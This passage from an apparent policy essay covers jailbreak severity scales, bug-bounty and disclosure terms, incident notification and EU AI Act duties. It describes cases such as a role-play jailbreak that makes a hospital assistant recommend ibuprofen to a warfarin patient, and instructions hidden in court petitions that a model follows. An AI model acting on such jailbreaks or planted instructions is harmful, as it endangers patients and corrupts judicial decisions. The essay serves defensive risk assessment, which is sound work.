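The two sides had no agreed way to rate the severity of the bypass. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10.

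The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or a significant acceleration of experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is how many kinds of target or task the technique works on. A technique that works on one vulnerability scores 0.
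- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks.

The sum of the four scores gives a level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if no quick fix exists or the jailbreak combines dangerously with another, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

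Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. At the time, a jailbreak would have scored highly if it made a model find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak, producing the same model behaviour, would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner now detects the flaw.

This approach makes sense for deciding which bypasses deserve an emergency response, since blocking what every other model provides achieves little. It also supports Anthropic's side of the argument about Fable, because the bypass would apparently be rated CJS-0 if other models could do everything in Amazon's report. But the rating depends heavily on which tools the assessor compares, and the assessor is currently often the company whose product is at fault. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI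 rulebook* agrees that the bypass was minor at most, while admitting limited knowledge, but describes the proposal as a bid to set rules for the whole industry.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released its own version 1.0, which the press reported in November 2026. The table compares it with the draft, based on Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

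| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Axes | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Highest score for capability gain | 4, for expert-level output with severe consequences | 3, for abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Highest score for breadth or scope | Works on many kinds of target or task | 3, for work in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
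| How the scores combine | One sum, which reviewers may raise | Severity and likelihood, with capability gain as both floor and ceiling |
| Zero capability gain | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | Not necessarily harmless; ordinary policies and security ratings apply |

The Forum's version is so similar to the draft that it looks like a revision, although Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic was involved. The clearest improvement is the warning that zero on the scale does not mean harmless. Using capability gain as a ceiling may be a step back, because it seems to leave less room to raise the rating of a technique that the formula underestimates. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

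### A fatal answer that scores zero

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Ibuprofen can cause dangerous bleeding in people on warfarin, so the hospital's AI assistant is supposed to advise them against taking it. The patient, who is in pain and tired of cautious answers, uses a role-play jailbreak copied from a forum. The assistant then recommends ibuprofen. The patient takes it for a week and could die from bleeding.

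Under Anthropic's draft, the capability gain is nil because anyone can buy ibuprofen and the jailbreak gives an attacker no ability that other tools lack. Scoring therefore stops at CJS-0, even though the technique is public and works on the first try. A reviewer might want to raise the level, but the draft does not explain whether reviewers can still do so after scoring stops. The Forum's version would at least direct the hospital to its ordinary procedures, but without guidance on how urgently to act.

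Both scales measure what an attacker gains from a cyberattack, so they don't fit this case, where nobody gains anything and the danger is harm to the patient. A scale for hospitals would have to start with the worst harm the answer could plausibly cause and whether doctors could reverse it. The MPIB benchmark's 0-to-4 scale of clinical harm could supply that part.

The hospital would then estimate how many patients are exposed and how likely somebody is to catch the mistake. Suppose 500 patients copy the role-play from the forum, 4% of them get advice that is dangerous with their own medicines, and a pharmacist or a warning label stops half of those. The expected number of patients who act on dangerous advice is

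500 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 10.

If the assistant could also order drugs for delivery, fewer people would have a chance to intervene, and the score would rise even though the jailbreak hadn't changed. Resilient Cyber criticises Anthropic's draft on this point, because the same technique has very different consequences in a customer service chatbot than in a model that controls live systems. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a rival scale from a bug bounty programme, counts how many models and vendors a technique affects, which would help a hospital group that runs several assistants.

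Adding such scores together would be a mistake, because a jailbreak that could kill might then rank low just because few patients were exposed to it. A safer rule would treat any jailbreak that could plausibly kill as urgent, and rank the rest by exposure and the chance of detection. For a court, a similar rule might treat as urgent any error that could affect someone's liberty or that nobody could correct on appeal.

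The history of CVSS also suggests tying each grade to an action. Resilient Cyber reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The replacement system sorts flaws by the decision they call for. A hospital's grades could likewise be "switch the feature off now", "restrict it today" and "fix it in the next release". Before adopting them, the hospital should check that two clinicians would give the same jailbreak the same grade.

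### Bounties and complaints about disclosure

People who find jailbreaks need somewhere to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading providers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

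OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted into the company's programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades each submission by criteria the researcher cannot see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. A researcher who finds that the same technique works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor.

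Keeping a jailbreak secret makes sense while it still works, because publishing it would help attackers. The case for secrecy weakens once the jailbreak is fixed, because a general description would then reveal little that attackers can use and would let buyers see how often a model fails. In software security, people who found a flaw could traditionally publish it after an embargo of a few months. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would restore that practice, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected providers immediately.

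Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is close to what they want. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it elsewhere. But the programme pays nothing. They think the difference between the two programmes reflects the pressure on Anthropic after the Fable suspension more than any difference in risk, which is plausible but hard to prove.

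They also suggest that providers may ignore reports because a written record that they knew of a danger could help somebody sue them. The evidence for this is mostly about incentives, and the unanswered email could equally reflect a small or disorganised safety team. Both writers also have a stake, as Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for providers, and Barton-Cooper has submitted jailbreaks himself. Their claims about the programmes' terms are easier to check than their account of providers' motives.

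Their longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would take reports, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected provider and publish how long the repairs took. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already submits reports about AI systems to the centre, though providers can choose whether to respond.

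The larger gap for a hospital is that the programmes cover weapons and hacking, so a nurse who finds a way to make an assistant recommend the wrong drug would probably have no provider programme to report it to. The hospital should give staff and patients a reporting address of its own, say how soon it will reply, and promise not to close the account of anyone who reports a problem in good faith. It will get more useful reports if it asks for the whole conversation and doesn't require the sender to know whether a jailbreak or an ordinary error caused the problem.

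### Who repairs what, and who has to be told

The organisation that first sees a failure often can't fix it. A hospital may see the patient's conversation, but only the model provider can retrain the model or the provider's own classifiers. The hospital can change what it controls, such as documents, permissions and its own filters. If a software company built the application between them, that company may be responsible for the system prompt and tools, and a report of the failure may have to pass through all three organisations.

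The contract should therefore divide the work in advance. A sensible division is for the hospital to contain the problem within hours, by switching off drug advice or sending those questions to a pharmacist, while the provider works on a lasting repair. Even after the provider says the jailbreak is fixed, the hospital needs to replay the original attack and the variants on its own application before lifting the restriction, because the provider cannot test local documents and tools it has never seen.

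The provider's duty to tell the hospital about changes is less settled. Anthropic has promised to notify government counterparts of significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards with them for testing, but this promise does not cover ordinary customers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an information-sharing agreement from March 2025, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as an agreement among the Forum's member firms, which do not include hospitals or courts.

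The Fable case shows how little warning a deployer can get. Willison's script, which sent the model a short message every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, less than five hours after the directive. The error message recommended Opus 4.8. A hospital that had built an assistant on Fable would have had one evening to switch to another model, with no time to test the replacement on the hospital's own cases.

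The return on 1 July could have caused a subtler problem, because the model kept its name but a new classifier sent more requests to Opus 4.8. A hospital's earlier test results would no longer have applied to the system its patients were using, and someone who checked only the model's name would not have noticed the change.

A hospital should therefore ask the provider for notice of any change to the model, the provider's classifiers or the fallback model. Notice should come before planned changes and within hours of emergency ones. It should give the new version, the kinds of request affected and the measured change in false refusals, but it need not include the working jailbreak. One named person at the hospital should receive these notices and have the authority to suspend the assistant until staff have repeated the tests. Clinicians need to hear about a change if it affects what they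 can rely on, for example if the assistant has stopped answering questions about overdoses.

Courts have an additional duty to address past errors, which may still affect people. Suppose a provider finds that for the previous three months its model had been following instructions hidden in petitions. Repairing the model protects future cases, but a judge may already have relied on a distorted summary. The court's technology office would have to tell the judges, who could decide which cases to review and whether to inform the parties. The office can identify the summaries that may be affected only if the tool recorded which version of the model produced each one, and on what date.

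## Whether public trust justifies stronger safeguards

If a court discovers that hidden instructions distorted three months of its summaries, people may also start to doubt tools in other courts that worked properly. This wider loss could be a reason to demand stronger safeguards than a court, hospital or ministry would choose for itself. The argument has five steps:

1. Patients, litigants and citizens usually cannot check expert advice, so they have to rely on trust.
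2. When one AI system fails, people also lose trust in other systems and in the institutions that use them.
3. Lost trust is slow to return.
4. The deployer whose system failed bears only part of the loss.
5. Society may therefore require more protection than the deployer would buy.

### Relying on advice one cannot check

In *The quest for trustworthiness*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2009) asks how patients and citizens can judge experts who have far more knowledge and power than they do. A chatbot's fluency makes that judgement harder. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) treat a government's use of AI as delegation. They ask whether people can understand and contest the resulting decisions, and whether the government could take the task back.

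People can rely on a system without trusting it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) points out that claimants typically cannot choose whether a person or an algorithm calculates their benefits, only whether to apply. A survey of trust in AI therefore doesn't measure what people will do. To measure reliance, a hospital should count how many patients use its assistant, how many follow its advice, and how many ask a nurse to confirm it.

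### How far one failure spreads

Longoni and colleagues ran 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas who lost 24 of her 56 weekly hours of home care. Half read that an algorithm had cut her hours, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make mistakes in the same job in Kentucky. The average rating on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Two similar experiments found about the same gap in a nationally representative American sample and among people with a background in technology.

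Longoni and colleagues' proposed explanation is that people think algorithms are all much alike. To test this, they told some participants that different states' algorithms were trained by different contractors and had very little in common. The rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was no longer clearly higher than the 4.45 for a person.

That belief may be more reasonable now than when the researchers ran their experiments. They thought government algorithms were unlikely to be similar, because agencies built their own or hired different contractors. Today many hospitals and ministries build on models from a few providers, so a jailbreak that works on one assistant may work on another. Someone who hears about the jailbreak has some reason to doubt both assistants.

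In three of the experiments, participants also rated how likely they would be to apply for a service if they needed it, from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely). For disability benefits, the average was 3.15 after an algorithm's failure and 2.63 after a person's. For cash assistance to poor families, the averages were 3.97 and 2.93. Participants were reporting only their intentions, and they still leaned towards applying for disability benefits after the algorithm's failure. Their expectation that their own state's system would also fail explained only 25% to 30% of these two gaps. The rest may reflect a general reluctance to deal with an algorithm.

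The larger limitation is that every participant read about a failure. The experiments show that distrust spreads further from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, but measuring how much a failure reduces trust would require a comparison group that had not read about one.

Experiments on deliberate wrongdoing gave more mixed results. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that installed malicious software on purpose as an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment (720 people), this damaged moral judgements of other assistants of the same kind, and the effect did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans. In the second (684 people), the assistant had a name and the questions were about all AIs or all humans. The misconduct then affected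 judgements of AIs in general but not of humans in general. The experiments measured whether people expected AIs to act morally and thought they deserved moral concern, which is different from trusting or using them.

Neither set of experiments measured the effect of a jailbreak, so they are an imperfect guide. Longoni's algorithms made errors without an attacker, and Manoli's assistant acted on purpose. In Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, the computer scientist Kai Shu says that jailbreaks can undermine public trust by amplifying disinformation, but the article gives no measurements. The public might blame the user who caused a jailbreak, but trust in the system could fall further after a prompt injection, because the user may be an innocent victim.

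A better experiment would show several groups the same dangerous answer but tell each group a different cause, such as an ordinary error, a jailbreak or planted text. Another group would not be told of any failure. Researchers could then let all the participants use a second assistant and count how often each group followed that assistant's advice.

### Whether lost trust returns

A loss of trust that fades within a week is a much weaker reason for regulation than one that lasts ten years. Longoni and colleagues questioned participants straight after the news story, so their results cannot show how long the loss of trust lasts.

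Earlier research found that after seeing an adviser make a mistake, people reduced their reliance more if the adviser was an algorithm than if it was a person, unless the algorithm could learn. A hospital that fixes a jailbreak and can show that the fix works may therefore keep more of its users than one that only apologises. But if people respond to any sign of learning, they may also trust a hospital whose fix blocks one wording of the jailbreak and misses the next.

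The claim that lost trust returns slowly is therefore plausible, but these experiments do not establish it. The rest of the argument does not depend on this claim, because even brief distrust is harmful if it leads somebody to miss a deadline for benefits or delay urgent treatment.

### Who bears the loss

The best evidence that one institution's algorithm failure reduces trust in others is another experiment by Longoni and colleagues, with 200 people. Participants read that an algorithm or a person working for the police in Allegheny County had failed to monitor and prevent child abuse. They then rated how much they would trust a different force, in Rhode Island, if it used an algorithm or a person for the same job. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the force with the algorithm and 4.02 for the force with the person, although neither had done anything wrong. Participants' expectation of another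 failure explained only about a quarter of that gap, so much of the gap may be due to dislike of police algorithms.

The public may also blame the deployer at fault too little. Longoni and colleagues cite research on brand scandals in which people judged a company less harshly when an algorithm, rather than a person, caused the harm. If this holds for AI assistants, and one assistant's failure also lowers trust in others, the hospital whose assistant fails loses less trust than it should, while hospitals with sound assistants lose trust through no fault of their own.

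A simple comparison shows how this could change the right level of protection. Let n be the number of serious incidents a safeguard prevents each year, L the deployer's loss from each one, H the harm to patients that nobody compensates, and T the loss to people who turn away from sound systems elsewhere. Let C be the safeguard's price and R the cost to patients of the extra false refusals. A deployer that considers only its own budget buys the safeguard if nL > C. Society should want it if

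n(L + H + T) > C + R.

Suppose a safeguard costs £40,000 a year and prevents an average of 0.4 incidents a year. If each incident costs the hospital £80,000, the safeguard saves it £32,000 a year, so the hospital has no financial reason to buy it. Adding £10,000 of uncompensated harm per incident raises the annual benefit to £36,000, still less than the safeguard costs. If each incident also causes £40,000 of losses among patients who avoid sound assistants at other hospitals, the annual benefit rises to £52,000, which justifies the safeguard's cost to society.

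The trust argument can therefore make a safeguard worth buying, but it doesn't justify every safeguard. If the false refusals cost patients £15,000 a year, the net benefit falls to £37,000 and the purchase is no longer worthwhile. These sums are invented, and T is the hardest to estimate because none of the experiments here measured it in money or in health.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill calls three common views "misconceived": that trust has declined, that people should have more of it, and that someone should rebuild it. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, she puts trustworthiness first and describes trust as the response to it.

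Her distinction is a serious problem for the argument. A pregnant patient who distrusts an assistant that recommends thalidomide is safer than one who trusts it. A deployer can also gain trust without improving anything, by hiding failures or advertising its safety. Longoni and colleagues eliminated the extra distrust of algorithms with one sentence about how different the algorithms were, although no algorithm had become safer.

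Counting only the loss of deserved trust can answer this objection. People lose something useful when they abandon a sound assistant because another one failed, but they are better off abandoning a vulnerable one. O'Neill's position leaves room for this because she treats trust as important. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, excerpted in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, she still finds convincing Confucius's view that a ruler should give up weapons and then food before giving up trust.

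With this change, trust is a reason for safeguards that make the system safer, but not for those that only make it look safe. Deployers also cannot use trust as an excuse to conceal a jailbreak, because any trust kept that way is undeserved.

### Visible safeguards and excessive reliance

A genuine safeguard can do harm if it makes people rely too heavily on the system. Suppose a hospital's assistant gives 1,000 answers, 950 of them right. Patients follow 70% of the right answers and, because they catch some mistakes, 60% of the wrong ones. The hospital then adds a "safety-checked" label, and the rates rise to 90% and 80%. Patients now follow 190 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. The label leaves patients worse off if following a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as following a right one does good.

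The result can differ if the label comes with a real improvement. If the new safeguard also reduces the wrong answers from 50 to 30, patients follow 24 wrong answers instead of the original 30. A deployer should therefore measure reliance before and after announcing a safeguard, and not assume that fewer errors will mean less harm.

Some evidence suggests that people trust visible safeguards too much. In another of Longoni and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the likelihood of mistakes at 5.39 for an algorithm working alone, 4.60 for a person, and 4.30 for an algorithm whose calculation a person would use to make the final decision. They did not know how well that person would check the calculation. The hospital-letter experiment suggests that a doctor who reads only a summary may miss almost every diagnosis it omits, so announcing such a review could increase public trust while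 adding very little protection.

The way a safeguard is described can affect how much people rely on a system, which is a reason to describe safeguards accurately rather than hide them or do without them. For example, people may rely more on a system if they are told "a doctor reviews every answer" than if they are told "a doctor reads a summary but does not see your original letter".

### The trust that safeguards can cost

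Safeguards can also damage trust directly. A patient or lawyer who is refused an answer to a serious question may decide that the assistant is useless and stop using it altogether. The experiments on spreading distrust tested wrong decisions, not refusals, so they cannot show whether one refusal also makes people distrust other systems. If it does, a strict filter could cause the kind of loss of trust that stronger safeguards are meant to prevent.

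If people learn that a ministry knew about a jailbreak for months and kept it secret, even those who were never at risk have reason to doubt its next assurance.

These objections limit which safeguards trust can justify, but they don't defeat the argument. The comparison should count the harm from false refusals, as it does with R above, including any trust they destroy. The reasons for keeping a working attack secret don't justify hiding that an incident happened or who may have received a wrong answer.

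### What trust adds to the case from harm

A deployer hardly needs to consider public trust when deciding whether to guard against the worst failures. A wrong methotrexate dose can kill, which is reason enough to check doses against a medicines database. The argument from harm also has better evidence, because testers can count dangerous answers much more easily than they can trace a loss of trust across a health service.

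An estimate of harm that counts only a failed system's users will be too low, because the failure can also damage other people's trust. For example, a family that reads about a faulty benefits system in another state and so never applies for help loses money, even though it never used the faulty system. Nobody can yet say how much harm such estimates miss.

Courts also need trust because losing litigants have to accept their rulings. A litigant has fair grounds for doubt if the other side could have planted instructions in the tool that summarised the case, even if the judge reached the right result. Courts therefore have a reason to protect their tools beyond preventing wrong rulings.

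Public trust is a weaker reason for stronger safeguards when a jailbreak does no direct harm, as when someone gets an official chatbot to swear and shares a screenshot. Any harm then comes from the public's reaction, which the existing experiments did not measure. A strict filter would burden ordinary users to prevent a harm that may not occur. The ministry would usually do better to explain what happened.

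### What EU law requires

Legislators can correct the deployer's incentives by requiring a minimum level of protection. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act does this for uses the Act classes as high-risk, setting requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, describes its aims as promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. These aims are closer to O'Neill's position than to a goal of raising trust. Penalties for breaking the rules also increase L, so the deployer or provider bears more of the loss it causes.

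According to the regulation, the high-risk requirements address dangers that include poor robustness and "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties". The quoted phrase fits an instruction planted in a referral letter better than a jailbreak, because a patient who jailbreaks an assistant is a user, not a third party. The robustness requirement may also cover jailbreaks, but the wording is ambiguous.

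One of the two ways the Act classes a use as high-risk is through a list of sensitive uses in Annex III, including some in justice and public services. In justice, the European Commission gives the example of a system that analyses a case and drafts a judgment, so a European equivalent of Brazil's Galileu would probably qualify. In public services, the Commission counts a system that checks whether someone is eligible for preventive screening, but not one that only identifies people who need such care. The list also includes triage of emergency patients.

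The other route into the high-risk rules covers products that already come under EU safety law. A medical assistant qualifies if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by an outside body. The 2026 regulation adds that functions meant only for user assistance or convenience do not make something a safety component, which probably excludes a tool that only books appointments.

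Several of the tools described earlier seem to fall outside both routes. A law firm's contract reviewer does not assist a judicial authority, and a chatbot that explains benefits without deciding who gets them does not assess eligibility. Tools that summarise consultations or draft policy briefings probably fall outside as well. Attackers still have reasons to target these tools, but the case for stronger safeguards for them still depends on contracts, professional duties and the deployer's own judgement.

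The high-risk duties have also not started. The regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as drafting judgments or deciding eligibility for public services | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems linked to regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

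A system already on the market when its compliance date arrives has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. This could discourage a provider from redesigning weak safeguards, because a significant change would make all the duties apply at once. It is unclear whether retraining a classifier would count as a significant change.

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. In the regulation, that date appears in the paragraph on systems already in use, although Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems in general. A ministry that introduces a new system in 2028 may therefore have to comply before 2030.

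The duties may also change before they apply. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the duties for product-linked systems because other EU product law protects people at least as well. The rules on attacks against a hospital's assistant may therefore come partly from medical-device law.

Cooley notes that the postponement of the high-risk rules did not affect the duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot, which began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. For more than a year, people may therefore know they are talking to a machine but have no assurance under the high-risk rules that it can resist attack.

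The regulation is more explicit about jailbreaks in its ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. From 2 December 2026, providers whose systems could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material will need reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them, and providers must correct misuse that they observe or that others report. This comes close to a legal duty of adaptive defence, and legislators could use it as a model for rules on medical advice.

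### Evidence a deployer could publish

A statement that an assistant is "secure" asks for trust without giving anyone a way to judge whether it is deserved. A hospital could instead publish a short account of each version of its assistant, such as this invented one:

- Twelve testers who knew how the defences worked spent 400 hours attacking the whole application in March.
- They tried 300 different attacks, and two produced advice that could have seriously harmed a patient.
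- Engineers blocked both within three days, and further variants of the two attacks then failed.
- The assistant wrongly refused 6 of 2,000 ordinary questions, and 5 of the 6 were about overdoses.
- Doctors caught 14 of 20 deliberate errors that the hospital had placed among the answers they review.

The account should include the underlying model and the date of the tests. Timothy Bates, a cybersecurity professor quoted by Communications of the ACM, expects attackers to break most defences relatively quickly, so an old result may be a poor guide to how well a defence works now. The hospital should also report real incidents, the number of patients affected and how long each repair took.

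Most patients would never read this, and few could tell whether 400 hours is a lot. But doctors' organisations, patient groups and journalists could compare hospitals on their behalf, which gives people who cannot check the advice some way to judge the hospital. The hospital would need an outside auditor to confirm the figures. It should also decide what to measure before testing begins, or it could publish only the flattering results.

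Finally, the hospital can test whether publishing the account improves people's judgement. It could show volunteers right and wrong answers, with and without the account, and compare how many of each they follow. If they follow more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, the account has helped. In the example of the "safety-checked" label, both rates rose by 20 percentage points, so the label made people more trusting without making them better at telling good advice from bad.
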